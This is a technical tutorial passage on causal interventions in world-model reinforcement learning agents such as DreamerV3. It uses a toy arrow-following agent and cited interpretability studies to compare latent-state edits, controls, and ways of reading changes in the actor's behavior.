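The code $z$ is −1 for a left arrow and +1 for a right arrow. The memory $h$ is a single number, negative if recent arrows pointed left and positive if they pointed right. The actor turns right with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = S(2h + z), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function $S$ turns log-odds into a probability. The encoder samples $z$ using

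$$\log \frac{P(z=+1)}{P(z=-1)} = 2h + \ell$$

where $\ell$ is $+\ln 9$ for a clear right arrow, $-\ln 9$ for a clear left arrow and 0 if there is no image. With an empty memory ($h = 0$), the encoder reads a clear arrow correctly 90% of the time. Without an image, only the prior log-odds $2h$ remain. The memory then updates:

$$h_{\text{next}} = 0.7h + 0.27z$$

The toy model computes its steps in the same order as Hafner and colleagues' equations for DreamerV3, but it has one binary variable instead of 32 categorical ones, and its memory does not take the action as input.

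The encoder follows the ideal observer's rule given earlier, written in log-odds. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) uses this rule to derive the best way to track a source that switches between two states with probability $H$ per step. While the observer is unsure, the new prior keeps a fraction $1 - 2H$ of the old log-odds. Once the observer is confident, the prior levels off at $\ln\frac{1-H}{H}$. With $H = 0.15$, the fraction is 0.7 and the limit is 1.73. The toy also keeps 0.7 of its memory at each step, and its prior log-odds level off at 1.8, so its memory roughly suits signs that change direction at one junction in seven. Unlike the optimal rule, the toy stores only the sampled code, not the strength of the evidence.

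### Seven versions of one step

After a long run of left arrows, the memory settles at −0.9, because $0.7 \times (-0.9) - 0.27 = -0.9$. Suppose the agent has this memory and sees another left arrow. The prior odds of $z = +1$ are $e^{-1.8} \approx 0.165$, and the arrow divides them by 9, so the encoder samples +1 only 1.8% of the time. The actor turns right with probability $S(-2.8) = 0.057$ if the code is −1 and $S(-0.8) = 0.310$ if it is +1. The average is

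$$0.982 \times 0.057 + 0.018 \times 0.310 = 0.062$$

The researcher now tries to make the agent behave as if the sign pointed right. The table gives the result of each edit. If the code is still sampled from the encoder's output after an edit, the result is an average over samples.

| Edit | Memory $h$ | Chance that $z = +1$ | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Repaint the arrow and re-encode | −0.9 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
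| Set $z$ to +1 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Add half the difference vector | 0 | $z$ is 0 | 0.50 |
| Set $h$ to +0.9 after encoding, keep $z = -1$ | +0.9 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Set $h$ to +0.9 before encoding | +0.9 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Set $h$ to +0.9 and $z$ to +1 | +0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |

**Repainting the arrow or setting the code.** Repainting the arrow multiplies the prior odds by 9 instead of dividing them by 9, giving odds of 1.49 and a 60% chance of $z = +1$. In the other 40% of cases, the encoder still outputs the code for a left arrow because of the memory. Overwriting the code removes those cases, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.21 and 0.31.

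The 0.21 probability of turning right is an average over runs. In each run the actor receives either −1 and turns right with probability 0.06, or +1 and turns right with probability 0.31. The encoder's 60% confidence can't be recovered from one sample. This resembles the loss of information that Vakalis found between DreamerV3's logits and its sampled code.

**Setting the code or the memory.** Changing the code $z$ from −1 to +1 adds 2 to the log-odds of turning right. Changing the memory $h$ from −0.9 to +0.9 adds 3.6, because the actor multiplies the memory by 2. The log-odds start at −2.8, so the first edit raises them to −0.8 and the second to +0.8. The corresponding probabilities of turning right are 0.31 and 0.69.

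The effect of the code edit on the probability also depends on the memory. With $h = -0.9$, the edit raises the chance of a right turn by 25 percentage points, from 0.06 to 0.31. With $h = 0$, the same edit raises it by 46 points, from 0.27 to 0.73. The logistic curve is steepest at a probability of 0.5, so the agent responds more to the sign when its memory favors neither turn.

**Setting the memory before or after encoding.** If the researcher sets $h$ to +0.9 before the encoder runs, the prior odds of a right arrow become 6.05. The real left arrow divides these odds by 9, leaving 0.67, or a 40% chance that the code is +1. The false memory therefore biases the agent's reading of the sign, which raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.79.

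*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) names these quantities. The total effect is the effect of a change when everything downstream can respond to it. The natural direct effect is the effect when the intermediate variable, here the code, stays as it would have been without the change. In the toy, the memory edit has a total effect of 0.73 and a natural direct effect of 0.63. Its natural indirect effect is 0.10, which is the effect of keeping the old memory but giving the actor the code that the new memory would have produced.

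These two effects add up to the total only because −0.9 and +0.9 are equally far from zero. If the researcher sets the memory to +0.3 instead, the total effect is 0.41 and the direct effect is 0.35. The change in code then adds 0.065 with the new memory but 0.038 with the old one.

The old code, −1, is still plausible after the memory edit. With $h = +0.9$ and a left arrow in view, the encoder samples it about 60% of the time, compared with 98% before the edit. The agent would encounter this combination of $h$ and arrow whenever a run of right arrows ended.

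**Adding half the difference vector.** The difference between the state after many right arrows, $(h, z) = (0.9, 1)$, and the starting state, $(-0.9, -1)$, is $(1.8, 2)$. Adding half of it to the starting state gives $(0, 0)$ and a probability of exactly 0.50. The memory value is reasonable, since ordinary sequences of arrows can bring $h$ close to zero. But the encoder only produces −1 or +1, so the agent never has the code $z = 0$.

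Setting $z$ to 0 also differs from being unsure about the sign. If the researcher leaves the memory at −0.9 and sets $z$ to 0, the agent turns right with probability 0.14. If $z$ is instead −1 half the time and +1 the other half, the average probability of turning right is 0.18.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that unnatural states are common. They compared ordinary and edited activations for three popular editing methods, including one that adds a difference of means. With each method, the edited activations differed more from ordinary ones than ordinary ones did from each other.

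Repainting the arrow and changing the memory before encoding both make the image conflict with the memory, and each raises the KL divergence between posterior and prior by 0.46 nats. But repainting the arrow raises the probability of a right turn by 0.15, while changing the memory raises it by 0.73, because it also changes the memory that the actor reads.

### What happens at the next junctions

Suppose the researcher sets $z$ to +1 and follows the agent for three more steps. With a clamp, the agent is in an imagined rollout, and the researcher sets $z$ to +1 again at every step. With a one-time edit, the agent is in the real corridor and keeps seeing left arrows. For simplicity, the example assumes that the encoder then samples −1 at all three later junctions, which happens with probability of about 89%.

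| Step | Clamp: $h$ | Clamp: P(right) | One-time edit: $h$ | One-time edit: P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0.31 | −0.90 | 0.31 |
| 1 | −0.36 | 0.57 | −0.36 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.74 | −0.52 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.83 | −0.64 | 0.09 |

At step 0 both edits give a probability of 0.31, because the memory has not changed yet. At step 1 both runs have the same memory, $0.7 \times (-0.9) + 0.27 = -0.36$, and only the code differs. The clamp sets the code to +1 and the real arrow sets it to −1, so the probabilities are $S(0.28) = 0.57$ and $S(-1.72) = 0.15$. The second probability rises to 0.17 if we include the 5% chance that the encoder misreads this arrow.

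After that, the memories diverge. Under the clamp, $h$ covers 30% of the remaining distance to +0.9 at each step, and the probability of turning right approaches 0.94, the value in the last row of the first table, where the researcher set both parts at once. The clamp also has to override the model less often, because the prior's own probability of sampling +1 rises from 0.14 at step 0 to 0.33, 0.51 and 0.64 at the next three steps.

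After the one-time edit, the memory returns toward −0.9. At step 1 it differs from the unedited memory by 0.54, and this difference shrinks by 30% per step. By step 10, the edited agent would turn right with probability 0.060, compared with 0.057 for the unedited agent.

*Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) discusses this kind of intervention, which temporarily changes a system's state without changing its dynamics or equilibrium. The measured effect of such an intervention depends on the time step. A researcher who looked only at step 10 might conclude that the code has no effect on turning, and looking only at step 0 would miss the change in memory.

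A one-time edit to the memory lasts longer in this agent than a one-time edit to the code, though both fade at the same rate. If the researcher sets $h$ to +0.9 at step 0 and the code is −1, the next memory is 0.36 instead of −0.9. The difference is 1.26, more than twice the difference the code edit makes.

### How much does the real arrow correct?

The researcher can separate the effect of the new frame from the fading of the memory by making the same one-time code edit and then letting the agent imagine the next step without a clamp. The memory at step 1 is still −0.36, but the code now comes from the prior, which samples +1 with probability 0.33. The agent turns right with probability 0.29, compared with 0.09 in an unedited imagined rollout. With a real left arrow, the probabilities are 0.17 and 0.06. The frame therefore reduces the edit's remaining effect from about 20 percentage points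 to 11.

The imagined version also helps explain why, in the DreamerV3 rollouts of Yao and colleagues, putting back the unedited memory one step after the edit removed most of the effect, while putting back the code removed little. The toy behaves similarly. At step 1, the edited memory is higher by 0.54. This raises the prior's chance of sampling +1 from 14% to 33%, so with the same random draws the code differs from the unedited run in only 19% of cases. At step 2, the average difference in memory is

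$$0.7 \times 0.54 + 0.27 \times 2 \times 0.19 \approx 0.48$$

The first term, 0.38, comes from the memory at step 1, and the second, 0.10, comes from the code. Restoring only the code therefore leaves a difference of 0.38, and restoring only the memory leaves 0.10.

In the runs where the code changes, it contributes 0.54, more than the memory's 0.38. The memory contributes more on average because it differs in every run. With other numbers, the code could contribute more on average, so this toy example shows how Yao and colleagues' result could arise, but not that DreamerV3 works this way.

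### An actor that ignores the code

Now suppose the actor gives $z$ no weight and turns right with probability $S(2h)$. The encoder and the memory update stay the same. With $h = -0.9$, the unedited agent turns right with probability $S(-1.8) = 0.14$. Here are two of the earlier edits again:

| Edit | Chance that $z = +1$ | P(right), original actor | P(right), actor ignoring $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
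| None | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Repaint the arrow and re-encode | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Set $z$ to +1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

Both edits change the code just as much as before, but neither changes the present action.

The edit can still change a later action. If the researcher sets $z$ to +1, the next memory is −0.36, and at the next junction the agent turns right with probability $S(-0.72) = 0.33$ instead of 0.14. This happens even if the next arrow points left, because that arrow can't affect this actor's choice until one step later.

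Grant and colleagues say that changes like this lie in the null-space of a computation, meaning they don't affect its output. They point out that a change can be harmless for one claim and misleading for another. In the toy example, the change to $z$ lies in the null-space of the actor but not of the memory update.

An edit can also change the present probability without changing the next memory. Suppose the original actor takes $z$ as input but the memory update omits it, so that $h_{\text{next}} = 0.7h$. Setting $z$ to +1 then raises the present probability to 0.31 as before, but the next memory is −0.63 with or without the edit. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* makes the related point that physical quantities may be readable from a model's state without affecting how that state changes.

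## What a change in the actor's behavior shows

An agent with a key is walking toward a locked door. A researcher removes the record of the key from its latent state, and the agent turns away. It is tempting to conclude that the agent was going to the door because it remembered the key. Written generally, with F for the fact in question, the inference is "we changed F, the action changed, so the agent acted because of F". It needs four premises:

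1. The edit changed F in the state that the actor reads.
2. The edit changed nothing else that matters to the action.
3. The agent could come to be in the edited state.
4. The actor responded to F, and not to a side effect of the edit.

If the new memory also records a later point in the episode, the agent may be turning away because time is short. If the new memory is a pattern of numbers that no episode could produce, the actor's behavior may change only because the input is unusual. Even if the edit avoids both problems, it may change the action through weights that play no part when the agent really loses a key.

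The direction of the edit also matters, because removing the key from an agent that has one tests why that agent is going to the door, while adding a key to an agent without one tests whether a key is enough to send it there. Suppose the agent goes to a door if it has a key or if the door is slightly open. If it has a key and the door is slightly open, removing the key changes nothing, but adding a key to an agent without one would send it to a closed door.

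### Which premises each technique supports

The table gives the premise that each technique supports best, the one it supports worst, and the best reply to that weakness.

| Technique | Most secure | Weakest | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint one frame | The state can occur, since the encoder computes the code | F changed: the memory may override the image | Check that the posterior moved, or repaint the whole history |
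| Repaint the whole history | The state can occur | Nothing else changed | Add a second pair of histories that differ in something useless |
| Overwrite categories of $z$ | Nothing else changed at that step | F changed: the categories may not stand for F, or others may repeat it | Decode the result, and overwrite every category that carries F |
| Copy a whole donor memory | F changed, if a probe can tell the two memories apart | Nothing else changed | Use several donors, with and without F |
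| Copy part of a memory | Nothing else changed, if the rest stays in place | The state can occur | Compare the result with recorded memories |
| Add a direction | F changed, if a separately trained probe confirms it | The actor responded to F | Add the same vector where F shouldn't matter |
| Clamp | F changed, and stays changed | The state can occur: real keys run out | Release the clamp when F should change |

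Copying part of one memory into another can produce an impossible state even when both memories are real. Grant and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, outside the disc. The same can happen when the natural states fill almost any other shape, except a box with sides parallel to the axes. The GRU's limits form such a box, so the range test can't detect these mixtures.

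A small distance between the edited state and recorded ones is weak evidence that the edit worked in the ordinary way. Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). They planted pathways in four language models. These pathways had no effect on any of the ordinary test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them.

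Some of the interventions that gave the expected answer had worked through a planted pathway, and researchers checked whether distance from natural states could identify them. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, where 0.5 is chance, so these misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others. On a verb-agreement task, the same measures never scored above 0.62.

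A test on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range from natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

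Dreamer's actor is small, so this test takes little compute. The researcher would record the range of each hidden unit's activation while the unedited agent turns away from doors, then keep each unit within its range during the edited run. If the edited agent no longer turned away, the edit would have depended on activations outside the ranges recorded in the unedited agent.

The problem may be uncommon in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, one kind of optimized edit relied on such neurons in about 30% of its successes on the verb task.

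### Edits that do more than the whole state

Searching for the edit that changes the action most is particularly risky. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such an edit can activate a dormant pathway, which makes the model behave as if a feature had changed. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example small enough to work through in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

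Suppose picking up a key changes two numbers in the memory by $(1, 0)$, and the actor responds only to the second number. The key then has no effect on the action, and copying both numbers from a donor with a key confirms this. If the researcher instead copies only the part of the change that lies along the diagonal, the edit adds $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The actor then responds to the change in the second number, even though picking up the key never changes that number.

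The actor's only inputs are $h$ and $z$, so copying both from a re-encoded run gives exactly that run's action probabilities. This makes copying the whole state a good reference for judging the effect of copying part of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove the equivalent result for language models. They also show that when a change is small, the effects of its perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole change. In that case, one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

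Copying a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire state does. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged movie reviews, copying one learned direction just before the output moved the answer 3.0 times as far as copying the entire state. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the whole state's effect, instead of simply to produce the desired answer, removed most of this kind of excess. A researcher who finds a "key direction" in Dreamer with twice the effect of a full donor state should suspect that the search produced the excess before concluding that the direction isolates the key especially well.

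### The immediate response and the later one

The immediate response is the change in the actor's action probabilities at the step of the edit, from $\pi(a \mid h_{30}, z_{30})$ to $\pi(a \mid h'_{30}, z'_{30})$. The actor computes these probabilities directly from the latent state, so this change is the best evidence of what information in the state the actor uses.

By step 33, the recurrent update has processed the edited state three times, the encoder has encoded three new frames using the altered memory, and the agent may have moved. If the agent opens the door then, this may be because it still has a false memory of a key, or because any agent standing in front of a door would try to open it.

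Replaying the unedited run's frames and actions after the edit isolates the effect of whatever remains of the edit in the latent state. To test the effect of the agent's path instead, the researcher feeds the edited run's frames and actions to a copy of the world model whose state was never edited, then runs the actor on that copy's latent state. If the actor still opens the door at step 33, the agent's new position is enough to explain the action.

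An edit can also change behavior later without changing it immediately. If an edit gives the agent a key in a room without doors, the agent has no reason to change course, but it may behave differently ten steps later when it reaches a door. The best time to test for the key is therefore when the agent has to choose whether to use it.

The edit that looks best can depend on when the researcher measures the effect. Yao and colleagues ranked eleven fitted editors by their gains in image accuracy. In four of the nine combinations of model and task, the best editor over the first step after the edit was not the best over eight steps. For later actions in an imagined rollout, the rollout's accuracy also matters.

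### Why separate edits need not add up

In the earlier example of the locked door, the probability of heading for the door was 0.9 without an edit, 0.6 with only the memory changed, 0.85 with only the code changed, and 0.2 with both changed. The separate edits lower it by 0.35 in total, but together they lower it by 0.7. The missing part is the interaction:

$$I = P(h',z') - P(h',z) - P(h,z') + P(h,z) = 0.2 - 0.6 - 0.85 + 0.9 = -0.35$$

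Half of the total effect therefore belongs to neither edit alone, because the effect of the memory depends on the code it comes with.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive this term for language models and show how large it can be. For a smooth actor, the same reasoning gives

$$I = \delta_h^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_z$$

Here $\delta_h$ and $\delta_z$ are the changes to the memory $h$ and the code $z$, and $\bar{H}$ measures how much the output's slope with respect to $h$ depends on $z$, averaged over the region between the four combinations. The interaction is zero if the actor's output is linear in $h$ and $z$ there. Otherwise it tends to grow with the size of either edit, which is another reason to choose donors close to the original state.

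Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by importance twice, once by putting each head's normal output into an altered run and once by putting its altered output into a normal run. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the normal and altered sentences differed by one word. In GPT-2 medium, on a task with less similar sentences, the correlation was only 0.15. A fact can therefore look important when a researcher adds it but not when they remove it.

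Two edits can seem to interact only because their effects are measured as probabilities. Suppose the log-odds of going to the door are −4, and editing $h$ and editing $z$ each add 3. The effects add exactly in log-odds, but either edit alone raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.27, while both together raise it to 0.88. Reporting log-odds alongside probabilities removes this source of interaction, and any interaction that remains in the log-odds comes from inside the actor.

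Editing $h$ before the encoder runs also changes the code $z$, so adding the effect of a separate edit to $z$ counts the code's effect twice.

### A world model that remembers and an actor that forgets

The world model can represent a fact that the actor doesn't use. The clearest evidence from a Dreamer agent comes from an experiment on forgetting. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained a DreamerV3 agent on four small grid-world tasks in sequence: opening a door with a key, crossing a room through a gap in a wall, getting past lava, and passing through two rooms. The world model had 17 million parameters and the actor 1.8 million. All experience stayed in the replay buffer, so the world model kept training on old tasks while the agent practiced new ones.

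Every 2,000 steps, Nijjer tested the agent for ten episodes on each task it had learned so far. A run passed if its final average return was at least 0.6 on each of the four tasks. All three runs failed, each only on the crossing task, where the final returns were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. Returns on the other three tasks stayed between about 0.79 and 0.96.

Nijjer then tested the other components on recorded episodes from old tasks, comparing the final agent with earlier checkpoints.

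| Component | What Nijjer measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward head | How well it separates successful steps from unrewarded ones in the crossing task, relative to when the agent learned the task | 0.99, 1.06, 1.01 |
| Critic | Average value of old-task states | Rose from 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Continue head | How well it recognizes the true end of an episode | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Actor | Final return in the crossing task | 0.35, 0.51, 0.25 |

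The reward head was also accurate on episodes from the agent's poor final policy, not only on the successful episodes in the buffer.

To test whether the world model still held enough information to restore the skill, Nijjer froze it and retrained only the actor on imagined rollouts that began in crossing-task states. With Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning, none of the three actors recovered reliably in 20,000 updates. One reached 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, one dropped to zero, and one never got above 0.57. With imitation learning, the actor generated imagined rollouts, the frozen reward head and critic scored them, and the actor learned to copy the best quarter. All three actors passed the recovery mark of 0.75 this way, after 2,000, 3,500 and 7,500 updates. The agent took no new steps in the environment.

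The imitation result is good evidence that the world model retained what the task required, but weaker evidence that the actor had lost the skill completely. Two of the three actors scored 0.66 before retraining, already above the 0.6 pass mark, and the actor generated the rollouts it learned to copy. Nijjer also doesn't establish why reinforcement learning failed on the same frozen model, though an overoptimistic critic is one possible explanation.

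The latent state also changed. When Nijjer encoded old crossing-task episodes with the final world model, the resulting states no longer led the actor to favor the old actions. The reward head and critic adapted to this drift because they continued to train on old data, but the actor did not adapt. So if a researcher edits the state with a vector that represented a key at an earlier checkpoint, that vector may no longer represent a key, even if both world models represent keys well.

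The finding depends on replay. *ARROW* (2026), a continual-learning method built on DreamerV3, also replays old experience to keep the world model accurate. Without old data, the world model itself can forget. *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent trained in one room and then another forgot almost everything about the first. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025), every baseline agent except one with a perfect memory of past data made larger prediction errors on a task after leaving it.

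Nijjer did not edit any latent states, and the tests covered rewards, values and episode endings rather than individual facts, such as a fact about a key. But an accurate readout from the state doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave accordingly. In an agent whose behavior doesn't match the readout, an edit might change the predicted reward as expected without changing the action.

### When the action doesn't change

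An unchanged action does not show that the fact is absent from the state. Even if the edit worked, there are several other explanations:

- **The actor doesn't use the fact.** It may never have learned to, or it may have lost the response, as in Nijjer's agents.
- **The fact doesn't matter yet.** An agent in an empty corridor may do the same thing with or without a key.
- **Another copy takes over.** GPT-2 small has "backup" attention heads that contribute little to one task until the main heads stop working. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disabling all 144 heads lowered the model's preference for the right answer less than disabling only the 26 heads known to perform the task.
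- **The preference is too strong.** If an edit lowers the log-odds of going forward from 8 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.993, and the agent will almost certainly still go forward.

Measuring log-odds instead of sampled actions solves the last problem. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends a similar measure, the difference between the scores of two answers, partly because probabilities can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

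The researcher has to read the state, usually with a probe, to find out whether it contains the fact. If the probe succeeds on new episodes but the edit has no effect, the state probably contains the fact without the actor using it in that situation. If the probe fails, a more flexible probe might still succeed.

### Controls

Each control below addresses a different alternative explanation.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out |
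|---|---|---|
| No change | Runs all the editing code with an edit of size zero | Programming errors, unmatched random draws, and tests that an unedited agent also passes |
| Random change of equal size | Replaces the edit with many random ones | Any disturbance of that size having the same effect |
| Wrong object | Edits the record of another object in the same way | A response to a change in any object |
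| Wrong time | Applies the edit when F shouldn't matter | A general push toward one action |
| Decoding the edited state | Looks at the reconstructed image or uses a separate probe | An edit that failed to change F or visibly changed something else |
| Reward head and critic | Checks whether predicted rewards and values change as F implies | An edit that affects the actor but doesn't work as F elsewhere in the model |

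The failed position edits in the discs experiment show why the no-change control matters. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* also describes a wrong-time control for single velocity changes and a wrong-vector control for double ones, and both gave the expected results.

Random vectors are often a weak control. In a memory with 8,192 coordinates, a random vector typically has only about 1% of its length along any one direction ($1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.011$). If the actor is sensitive to only a few directions, most random vectors will barely affect it. A stronger control is the difference between two recorded memories that match on the key, rescaled to the length of the real edit. This moves the state along directions in which it varies in practice.

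Random controls are also useful when the researcher restores part of the state. Yao and colleagues compared the resulting losses with those after random edits in twelve cases across DreamerV3 and STORM. The confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only five cases.

Changing an edit's size can show whether its effect is weak because the edit is small. On DreamerV3 in Crafter, Delayed LoReFT's edits had an average length of 5.9, compared with 73.6 for the reference patch. Stretching them to the reference length changed their sustained effect from −0.17 to −0.33 points, so the larger edits did more harm.

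Replacing a fact with a natural alternative is usually a better way to remove it than adding noise. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, adding noise to the input produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping in a related name. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it doesn't normally enter. This is a reason to remove the key by substituting the memory of an agent without one, rather than by scrambling the memory.

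Decoding a single frame won't reveal a fact that the camera never shows, such as whether a door will open. To test this, the researcher can run an imagined rollout in which fixed actions take the agent to the door, then check whether it opens in the decoded frames. If there is a reward behind the door, the reward head's predictions can confirm the result.

However, the reward head and critic can be wrong about imagined states. In the lava task, Nijjer's first method for grading rollouts kept counting rewards and values after the imagined episode had ended. Because the critic's values for states after the end were essentially noise, the agent walked into the lava in between 10% and 38% of the rollouts that the method selected for imitation. A researcher should stop counting rewards and values once the continue head predicts the end. The critic also learns from the same imagined rollouts as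 the actor, so its agreement with the actor is not independent confirmation.

### Choosing a technique and comparing results

| Question | Technique | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent respond to where the ball appears to be? | Repaint the ball and re-encode the frame | Immediate action probabilities, compared with repainting it in place |
| Does the response pass through the current code? | Overwrite or copy $z$ and keep $h$ | Immediate action probabilities |
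| Does the agent use something it can no longer see? | Copy $h$ from a matched history before encoding | Action probabilities with identical frames |
| Does the actor read it directly from the memory? | Edit $h$ before and after encoding | All four combinations of $h$ and $z$ |
| Does one direction stand for the fact? | Add the direction in many situations | Log-odds where the fact should matter and where it shouldn't |
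| Does the model preserve the change? | Edit once, then replay the frames or imagine | The remaining difference at each step |
| What would the model predict if the fact stayed true? | Clamp it in an imagined rollout | Predicted frames and rewards, with fixed and free actions |
| Is the fact in the state at all? | Train a probe | Accuracy on new episodes |

Agreement between two techniques is strong evidence only if they have different weaknesses. Repainting the ball and overwriting the code work well together because only repainting relies on the encoder. Agreement between a full-history edit and a copy of the whole memory it produces, made before encoding, adds no evidence because the two have to agree. A key vector averaged from the same pairs of histories is only slightly more independent, since it also contains any other difference that is consistent across those pairs.

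When different interventions give different results, the disagreement can help locate the cause. If repainting the ball changes the action but overwriting one category doesn't, the ball's position is probably spread over several categories. If overwriting the code changes the action but repainting doesn't, the memory may have outweighed the new image in the encoder. The researcher can check this in the posterior. If a one-time edit fades but a clamp has a lasting effect, the actor responds to the edited information but the world model doesn't preserve it.

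If copying in a full donor memory makes the agent turn away from the door but subtracting the key vector does not, the donor may differ in more than the missing key, or the vector may capture only part of how the memory represents the key. Trying other donors without a key and checking the subtraction with a separate probe would help distinguish these explanations. It is more worrying if subtracting the vector turns the agent away but donors without a key do not, even when the researcher copies $h$ and $z$ together. In that case, the vector is probably changing the action in a way that losing a key never does.
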